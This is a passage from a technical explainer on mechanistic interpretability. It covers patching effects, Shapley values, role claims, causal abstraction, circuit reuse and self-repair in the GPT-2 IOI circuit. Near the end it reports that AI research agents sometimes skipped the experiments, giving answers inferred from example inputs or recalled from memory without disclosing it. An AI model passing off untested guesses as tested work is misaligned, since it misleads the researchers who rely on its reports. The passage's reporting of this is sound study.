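so that NIE = PIE + INT. Suppose that the score is 1 if both the component and the rest of the model carry the right information, and 0 otherwise. The noising effect is then 1, the denoising effect is 0, and the interaction is +1. If either source is enough for a score of 1, the noising effect is 0, the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If each source simply adds 0.5, both effects are 0.5 and there is no interaction.

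Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, comes close to the case where either source is enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it on their 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with the three-name sentences as the contrast. Restoring head 9.9 alone in a run on the three-name sentences, which have no repeated name, raises the logit difference by 2.575 (its PIE). Replacing it alone in a normal run lowers the logit difference by 0.294 (its NIE). The interaction term, INT, is −2.281. Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by PIE and twelfth by NIE.

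PIE and NIE even differ in sign for head 9.6, another name mover. Its PIE is +1.085 and its NIE is −0.473, so in a normal run the model does slightly better when this head carries the wrong information. The head ranks second by PIE and 142nd by NIE.

A negative interaction means that the head makes less difference when the rest of the model has read the normal prompt. It doesn't show which other components are responsible. Backup heads are an obvious candidate, but checking this requires patching heads together. The figures are also averages over quite different prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE varies from pair to pair by more than its mean (heads 9.9 and 9.6 are among the four exceptions).

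### The same names for different quantities

Papers are hard to compare because their terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that already used them in more than one way. In 2001, Judea Pearl defined the "natural indirect effect", which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. They follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's usage and attribute the names PIE and NIE to him. But in *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues note that what they call the NIE is VanderWeele's "total indirect effect".

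The term "activation patching" is also ambiguous. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mostly use it for putting the contrasting value into the normal run, which gives the NIE, but Baroni and colleagues define it as putting the normal value into the contrasting run, which gives the PIE.

"Direct", "indirect" and "total" also change meaning between papers. In mediation analysis the cause is the change of prompt, which acts through the component. Everything that passes through the component is therefore "indirect", including what it writes straight to the logits. The "total effect" is $Y(a) - Y(a')$, the effect of changing the whole prompt. For McGrath and colleagues the cause is the change to the component, so their total effect is the NIE, apart from its sign, when the replacement value comes from the contrasting prompt. Comparing two papers safely therefore requires checking which runs each one subtracted.

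### When the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each effect and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Contrasting prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes from singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
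| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | the first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The choice of effect makes almost no difference on subject-verb agreement, but on IOI in GPT-2 medium, a head's rank by one effect barely predicts its rank by the other.

Most of the variation comes from how different the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

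$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output changes between the prompts, and $\delta_B$ is how much everything that bypasses the component changes. $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the score, as a function of the stream that both of them feed into. Because the formula multiplies the two changes, the interaction shrinks faster than the effects themselves when the prompts get closer.

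For example, suppose the score is the product of $m$, which the component supplies, and $b$, which the rest of the model supplies, with $m = b = 1$ on the normal prompt. If both are 0 on the contrasting prompt, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1. If both are 0.9, the NIE is 0.10, the PIE is 0.09 and the interaction is 0.01. The model does the same computation in both cases, but changing the contrasting prompt reduces the interaction from all of the NIE to a tenth of it.

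The interaction is also zero if the curvature is zero. This happens when the later layers are affine over the relevant range, meaning they only take weighted sums and add constants. The effects of the component and its bypass then add, however far apart the prompts are.

Some common test cases come close to this. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know the models' circuits in advance. It keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that does not distinguish the NIE from the PIE could pass most of these tests and still misrank the heads of GPT-2.

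Choosing close prompts just to make the rankings agree would be a mistake, because such prompts can hide components. The necessity tests showed, for example, that swapping the names hides the induction heads.

### Averaging over what else is missing

The NIE and the PIE measure a component's effect at two extremes, when the rest of the model has all of the right information or none of it. Another approach is to average the effect over many intermediate states, but the result then depends on how much weight each state gets.

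The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the components to an empty model one at a time, in some order, and crediting each with the change in the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ components,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

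where $N$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are active.

In the invented network, with S left running, $v$ is 0 with neither A nor B, 2 with A alone, 1.5 with B alone and 2 with both. A adds 2 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. For B, the average of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75. The two values add up to the full score of 2.

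*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is provably the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), and interchangeable components get equal shares (symmetry). A component that never changes the score gets zero (null player), and if one adds two scores together, each component's shares add too (linearity). The null player property is useful here because neither the direct effect nor the single-ablation loss could distinguish B from an unconnected part, whereas B has a Shapley value of 0.75 and the unconnected part has a value of 0.

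Uniqueness doesn't determine which components should be players, though. If S is a third player instead of a fixed background, nothing works until S is added. The Shapley values become 1.25 for S, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. A's share falls by more than half, although the network is the same.

The same calculation works for a real head if we treat the head and the rest of the model as two players. The head's Shapley value is then the average of its NIE and PIE, which is about 1.43 for head 9.9. This average splits the interaction evenly between the head and the rest of the model, and it doesn't describe either the normal run or the contrasting one.

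The number of sets doubles with each added player, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ of them. Exact Shapley values are therefore practical only for small games. In the preprint *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the players are the query, key and value inputs of a single head. These form only eight sets, so one can run the head on every mixture of normal and contrasting inputs. The three shares add up to the head's total importance.

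### Component modelling

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, sample sets of components to ablate instead of enumerating them all. For a given input, they ablate a random 5% or 10% of the model's components, record the output, and repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were left intact. Each component's coefficient is its estimated contribution.

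Their main tests used image classifiers. The smallest had 2,306 components, and they fitted its regression to 50,000 random ablations per image. They then tested how well the coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations. The correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for scores obtained by ablating one component at a time. On a larger network, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.34. So the coefficients, which average over many ablations, predict what happens when many components are missing at once better than the one-at-a-time scores do.

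The predictions are most accurate when the share of components ablated is the same as in the data used to fit the regression. On the larger network, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of the components instead of 5%. They caution that the coefficients estimate the effect of setting weights to zero, which isn't the same as removing the components.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues instead averaged over random choices of which later heads to hold at their normal values, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which heads will compensate. This raised the name movers' NIE from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the NIE of the backup name movers as a group from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers now ranked above the backups.

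Averaging loses information about when a component matters. B's Shapley value of 0.75 is the mean of 1.5 and 0, but a component that always added 0.75 would have the same value. To understand what the intact model is doing, a researcher needs to tell these two cases apart.

The following table gives A's and B's contributions under each method, with S left running. For the regression, I assume only that each part is independently missing 10% of the time.

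| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the intact network | 2 | 0 |
| Loss when removed alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain when added with the other missing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Regression, each part missing 10% of the time | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Every row is a correct measurement of the same network, and a different replacement value would change the rows again. A contribution figure is therefore incomplete unless the paper also reports what replaced the component's output (the baseline) and which other components were missing and how often (the averaging rule).

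## How does one show what a component does?

A contribution figure doesn't describe what a component does, even when the paper gives the baseline and the averaging rule. Two heads might each raise the logit difference by 1, one because it copies "Mary" from earlier in the sentence and the other because it favours women's names. They would behave differently on a sentence about Mary and Alice. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a claim about each head's functional role and a test that the claim could fail.

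### What a role claim contains

A complete role claim states what the component reads, what it computes, what it writes, and which later component uses the result. Here is how Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit:

| | Duplicate-token heads | Name mover heads |
|---|---|---|
| Read | the second "John" and the tokens before it | the names, from the final position |
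| Compute | whether this token has occurred before, and where | which name to attend to |
| Write | the position of the first "John" | the attended name, so as to raise its logit |
| Used by | the S-inhibition heads | the unembedding |

Many published descriptions fill in only part of this. "Attends to names", for example, covers only what a head reads. It is true of both the name movers and the negative name movers, which have opposite effects on the output.

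The philosopher Robert Cummins described this kind of role in *Functional Analysis* (1975), where he defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. ("Contributes" here refers to a job, not to a number.) The heart's function is to pump, relative to the body's capacity to circulate blood. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise isn't a function relative to that capacity because it does nothing for circulation. Other philosophers define a part's function by its history, as the effect that explains why the part is there. Cummins's version suits circuits better, because a researcher can say what head 9.9 does without knowing why training produced it.

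On this view a function is always relative to a capacity, so one head can have different functions in different tasks. Researchers first described induction heads, for example, as continuing a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to B and raises B's score. In the IOI circuit, induction heads attend in the same way, but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

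It therefore matters whether a label describes a component's role in one task or across all inputs. The preprint *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked a label from an earlier study of IOI in the small open model Pythia-160M, which had called head 2.6 a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It may still act as a previous-token head on IOI sentences, but the label does not reliably describe what it does on other text.

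### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence for a component's role is what activates it. In the preprint *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that studied a two-layer transformer whose task was to compute what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". The agent saw that the size of one MLP layer's output differed between "x" and other tokens, and guessed that the layer detects "x". The guess is reasonable, but the layer could respond to "x" without anything later using the response.

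Attention patterns are more specific, because they show which positions a head reads from. They don't show what the head writes.

A researcher can use a head's weights to learn what it would write to the residual stream. The output-value (OV) matrix determines what the head adds when it attends to a given vector, and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. This doesn't show whether the promotion affects the model's answer. In the circuit that Khan and colleagues later studied in Llama-3-8B, some heads seemed to promote the right answer but had little effect when the researchers intervened on them.

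The strongest evidence for a component's role is an intervention whose outcome we can predict from that role. To test the "x" detector, the agent planned to swap the layer's activations between "x" tokens and other tokens. If the guessed role is right, the model should then count as though an "x" were another token, and vice versa. An ablation would only have shown that the counts get worse, which we would also expect under many other roles.

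This ordering isn't strict, because an intervention covers only the prompts it was run on, while a test on the weights also applies to untried inputs. The best-supported roles have evidence from both methods.

### The case for the name movers

Wang and colleagues found their heads with a form of path patching, which replaces a component's output along only some routes through the network. To find the heads that act directly on the logits, they made the swap only on routes that avoid other attention heads, so later heads couldn't respond to the change, although MLP layers could. The logit difference dropped sharply when they patched heads 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0, and rose sharply when they patched 10.7 or 11.10.

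This showed which heads act on the output, but not how. Wang and colleagues found that the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They guessed that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to.

If the guess is right, a head that attends more to a name should write more in the direction that raises that name's logit. Across 500 samples, the correlation between the two was above 0.81, for the right name and the wrong one alike. A correlation like this could still come from something else in the sentences, so Wang and colleagues also tested copying on the weights. The procedure was as follows:

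1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended to that position and nowhere else.
3. Convert the result to logits.
4. Check whether the same name is among the five highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary.

For all three heads, the name appeared more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, against 12% for an average head, so they also copy names, but with the opposite sign. The test is limited because it feeds each head a vector from the start of the network, whereas in normal operation the head reads a stream that nine or ten layers have already changed.

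The copying test also doesn't show why the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries and traced this selection to the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Replacing what these four send to the queries moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". A name mover therefore copies a name, but other heads determine which name it copies.

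Finally, Wang and colleagues used the whole account to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The test is also stronger evidence about the detection of repeated names than about copying.

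Together, these results are good evidence that the three heads copy the name they attend to. They don't show that the heads are necessary, and the model performs nearly as well with all three knocked out.

There is less evidence for other roles in the same circuit. Wang and colleagues confirmed on random tokens that the duplicate-token heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token. They did not check the weights to confirm that these heads detect matches or copy positions, and they list both checks among the tests they had no time for.

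### Swaps that should and shouldn't matter

One of their experiments on the early heads is a small version of a more general test. They believed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself, so they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that carried a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. The proposed role predicted both the large effect and the small one.

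Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, applies this reasoning to an entire explanation at once. The explanation has to state which features of the prompt each component's output depends on. The experimenter then replaces each output with the component's output on a random prompt that shares those features. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

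A vague explanation can easily pass a causal scrubbing test. An explanation in which every component depends on the whole prompt permits no swaps, so the scrubbed model is identical to the original. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation permits many swaps. The score is also an average, so gains on some prompts can offset losses on others.

In causal abstraction, the researcher instead starts by writing down an algorithm with named variables, then matches each variable to a part of the network. The researcher tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and treats causal scrubbing, ablation and patching as special cases.

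Their main example takes two pairs of shapes as input. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), then checks whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal.

| | First pair | Second pair | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | false |
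| Source input | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base input with $Y_2$ from the source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | true | **true** |

The last row is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on the base input but gives the neurons matched to $Y_2$ the values they had on the source input. The network should then output "true", although it outputs "false" on both inputs without the intervention. We would not expect damage alone to cause this change.

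There are 81 possible inputs, so each of the two variables has 6,561 combinations of base and source. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement this algorithm, and it gives the predicted answer every time. For other networks, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Neurons can get a perfect score even if we have assigned them the wrong role. Suppose that the neurons matched to $Y_2$ only carry the second pair of shapes forward, and a later layer checks whether the two shapes match. Copying the pair from the source input would change the output exactly as copying the result of the comparison would, so this network would also score 100%. The test shows that these neurons affect the answer as $Y_2$ should, but not that the comparison has already happened there.

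The swapped values also come only from real inputs, so the test doesn't cover states that no input produces. In a trained network, one must also find the variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a method that searches for a suitable rotation of the hidden vector. The more freely a method can search, the less surprising a high score is, unless the score stays high on inputs that the search didn't use. Passing the test also doesn't rule out other algorithms that would pass it.

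### Do heads keep their roles across tasks?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects, both in GPT-2 medium. The second task lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it, although their prompts look different.

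Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% most important heads for each task. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. They note that there is no settled way to measure overlap and that a head can be in both circuits without doing the same job in each, so they repeated the tests for copying. Many of the heads that copy names in IOI attend to colour words in the other task and raise the scores of those words. The label "name mover" is therefore too narrow for these heads, because they copy whichever listed item they attend to.

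The main difference was how the model selects the item. Three "content gatherer" heads attend to the question and pass information about which object it concerns to the mover heads. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention from these heads to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to what random guessing among three colours would give. Blocking random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at about 49.9%.

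The inhibition heads were active on the colour task but didn't help. They attended to all three colours in the question as well as to the answer of a worked example, so they suppressed both right and wrong options. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. In Cummins's terms, these heads have a function relative to IOI but none relative to naming colours, even though they write the same kind of signal in both tasks.

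Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does on IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is strong evidence that the inhibition and mover heads work together in the same way on both tasks, because a prediction based on IOI held on the other task.

Roles carry over less reliably between models. Merullo and colleagues call head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium a negative mover. It attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, so unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, it helps with the task. It also has the largest effect of any head when measured by path patching.

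Reuse can also work in only one direction. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter model on ten string-editing operations. They found a circuit of neurons for each operation and tested it on the others. The circuit for writing a string twice could also copy it once with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit scored 0% on writing it twice, presumably because it lacks whatever starts the second copy. These results concern whole circuits, so they don't show that any single neuron keeps its role across tasks.

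### Automating role descriptions

Finding roles by hand takes months, and researchers have begun to automate it. One approach is to reduce roles to something a program can measure. The preprint *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that importance and role should be found together, since a component matters because of the job it does. Its method labels each important component "functional" if it transforms its input, or "passthrough" if it mostly moves it. The label depends on how much the component changes the similarities between the vectors at different positions.

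The resulting circuits score well on necessity. On an acronym task in GPT-2, removing the circuit cut accuracy by 97.5%, compared with an average of 54.7% for circuits from activation patching. These drops in accuracy are weak evidence about whether the labels are right. Zheng and colleagues treat the name movers as functional and the S-inhibition heads as passthrough, although copying a name seems as much a case of relocation as anything else in the circuit. For a single neuron, whose output is one number, the metric's normalisation step removes everything but the sign. The two labels also trade specificity for generality, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a researcher could not use either to predict what a head will do on a new sentence.

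The other approach is to have a language model do the research. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a known circuit, 20 prompts and standard tools for inspecting attention, projecting outputs onto the vocabulary and patching. For each component, the agent studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. A second model, GPT-5, then tried to match each of the agent's descriptions to one in the published research.

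Across six published circuits, the agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the human ones, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well. Haklay and colleagues also found that Claude could reproduce the IOI circuit from memory, including the head numbers and what each head does, although its output during the analysis never mentioned that it recognised the task.

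One test of whether the agent was using its experiments at all mixed scrambled data into the results. Accuracy on IOI barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall, but the earlier stability could reflect either memory or an ability to see the pattern through the noise.

One run on head 9.9 shows that a plausible description can still be wrong. The agent concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action, but that choice depends on the S-inhibition heads, not on this head alone. The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of the name, which is hard to reconcile with the copying test.

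Since the published labels may be wrong, Haklay and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't rely on them. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They used the size of this change to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The published groups for the coloured-objects task scored only 0.02. But a low score doesn't prove a grouping wrong, because heads in different layers may have the same role even if their weights aren't interchangeable.

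Khan and colleagues avoided both memorised answers and doubtful labels by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, with 163 components between them. They left out the two IOI models. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then chooses one of five general labels and writes a description, which two language models grade. They also tested HyVE with three of its four underlying models on ten components that add three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and people graded the results.

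| Model running HyVE | Right label | Description score (0 to 1) | Code ran without error | Llama-3-8B roles fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% | not tested |

The label scores overstate performance, because 72 of the 163 components share one label and always choosing it would score 44%. The description scores are more informative, and even the best is well short of 1. Gemini had the highest description score on the small transformers but got seven of the ten roles in Llama wrong. It often treated a head as a cause of the answer only because the head's output pointed towards the answer.

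Proposing a component's role was usually easier than testing it. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations. More of the failures came from tests that didn't address the whole hypothesis or code that didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed.

Yet removing the testing stage lowered the description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the correct descriptions were apparently good guesses from observation. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs. A grader who compares only the final descriptions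 would give those answers the same credit as tested ones.

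## Why can a component contribute a lot and still not be necessary?

The three name movers in GPT-2 small write the correct name to the output on IOI sentences, but the model does the task almost as well without them. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

Other heads compensate for most of the loss. Gong and colleagues found that the summed direct effects of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal. That rise of 1.11 is about four times the net loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A and B in the invented network show the same pattern.

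A small loss from an ablation therefore doesn't show that the component contributed nothing. The backups also contributed in the intact model, where their direct effects totaled 0.57, more than a fifth of the logit difference.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Their 1,209 prompts each called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They followed the logit of the model's top answer through three steps:

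1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer.
2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Record all the direct effects again and see which later layers have changed.

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating an attention layer that promoted the model's top answer substantially raised the direct effect of one later attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers push the top answer down in the intact model, and they pushed it down less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this push "erasure".

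Both responses reduce the damage from an ablation, which is why the direct effect exceeded the ablation effect in most layers. A layer can add 1 to the logit even though removing it lowers the logit by much less than 1.

McGrath and colleagues measured the response to removing a layer by summing the changes in direct effect over all later layers, and called this sum the compensatory effect. A layer's direct effect on a prompt best predicted the compensation after its removal at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, with larger direct effects leading to larger responses, and not how much of the damage the model repaired. The amount repaired was lower, at about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers.

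Layer 23 is also a poor example of other components taking over from an ablated layer, because almost all of the response there came from the MLP layers that erase. Attention layers contributed more to the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

A toy model in the same paper separates the two mechanisms. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is what a component writes, $u$ is the value it normally writes, and $f$ is the response of everything later. Removing the component means setting $x$ to 0. There are two simple ways for the removal to make no difference to $y$:

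$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

The component has the same direct effect in both networks, and its total effect is zero in both. With erasure, something later always cancels the component's contribution, so the output is 0 whether or not the component is there. With self-repair, the component's contribution reaches the output, and something later supplies $u$ when the component doesn't, so the output is $u$ either way.

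### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda turned to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head's direct effect is to add 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In the invented network, A has a direct effect of 2, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.5, so the self-repair is 1.5, which is the amount B adds.

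Measured self-repair can also be negative. If removing a head with a positive direct effect lowers the correct token's logit by more than that effect, later components must have relied on the head and now do worse. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. Their formula adds up every change after the head, so a measured self-repair of 0.3 could be 0.5 of repair minus 0.2 of breakage.

One study ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, using resampling. For many of the later heads, it found self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing head. Other model families showed it too. But the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens the later components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. A head's direct effect on a token often had no clear relationship to the damage from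 ablating it, even for one head in Pythia-410M whose direct effects were large.

Self-repair is often less of a problem when the goal is only to find a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. A head that loses half of its measured effect to self-repair will often still stand out. The name movers are harder to identify because the model repairs nearly all of the damage from ablating them.

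### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair is only rescaling by the final normalisation, with no other component taking over. For example, the attention and MLP layers in Pythia-1B run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer, and Rushing and Nanda still measured self-repair there.

Across many layers and several models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication because they had to cap each token's figure between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The estimate is also based on single logits, measured on the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects.

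Normalisation explains much less of what happens in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact run, removing the name movers still increased the backups' importance by about 80% as much as before.

Anti-erasure is a second source of repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. The net gain is 0.3. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head.

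Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons help most varies across tokens. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they studied. About 40% of the layer's neurons also seemed to change slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

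Neither mechanism explains why backup name movers would start copying names. Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, several heads in different layers can do the same job. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the residual stream still indicates that the job is needed, so a later head does it.

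Two observations about GPT-2 small fit this account. The backups sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names on IOI sentences too. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because skipping the layers in between amounts to ablating them all, which puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

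There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous-token and induction heads don't have backups. The S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of steps in which successive heads don't seem to perform the same job.

It is also unclear why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages the network to develop spare capacity. But dropout can't be required, because DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without it and the model still self-repairs. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

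### Was the opposition there all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, preprint) argues that most of what looks like self-repair is a relationship that already exists in the intact model. Some later components always counteract a signal from an earlier one, in proportion to its strength. Ablating the earlier component weakens the signal, so the later components counteract it less.

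Ablating A can't show how B responds when A's signal is weakened but not removed, because ablation compares only two states. B adds 0 when A is intact and 1.5 when A is missing. It might be a switch that stays off until A's signal is nearly gone, or it might respond in proportion, adding 0.75 when A's signal is at half strength. Removing A completely gives the same result either way, so telling the two apart requires reducing A's signal gradually.

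Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a chosen strength, or dose, $\lambda$:

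$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint value, which favours neither verdict. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its value from the partner statement.

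At each dose they measured what a later direction $r$ contributes to the right verdict. A direction here is a neuron or another fixed output vector in the weights, which the model scales up or down depending on the prompt. To find its contribution, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement, under the same intervention, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. They found that the contribution follows a straight line between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$:

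$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. If the slope is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If the slope is positive, the direction passes the signal on, and they call it a relay. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B lowered the score of the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model. It lowered the score less as the dose fell, and at low enough doses it raised the score.

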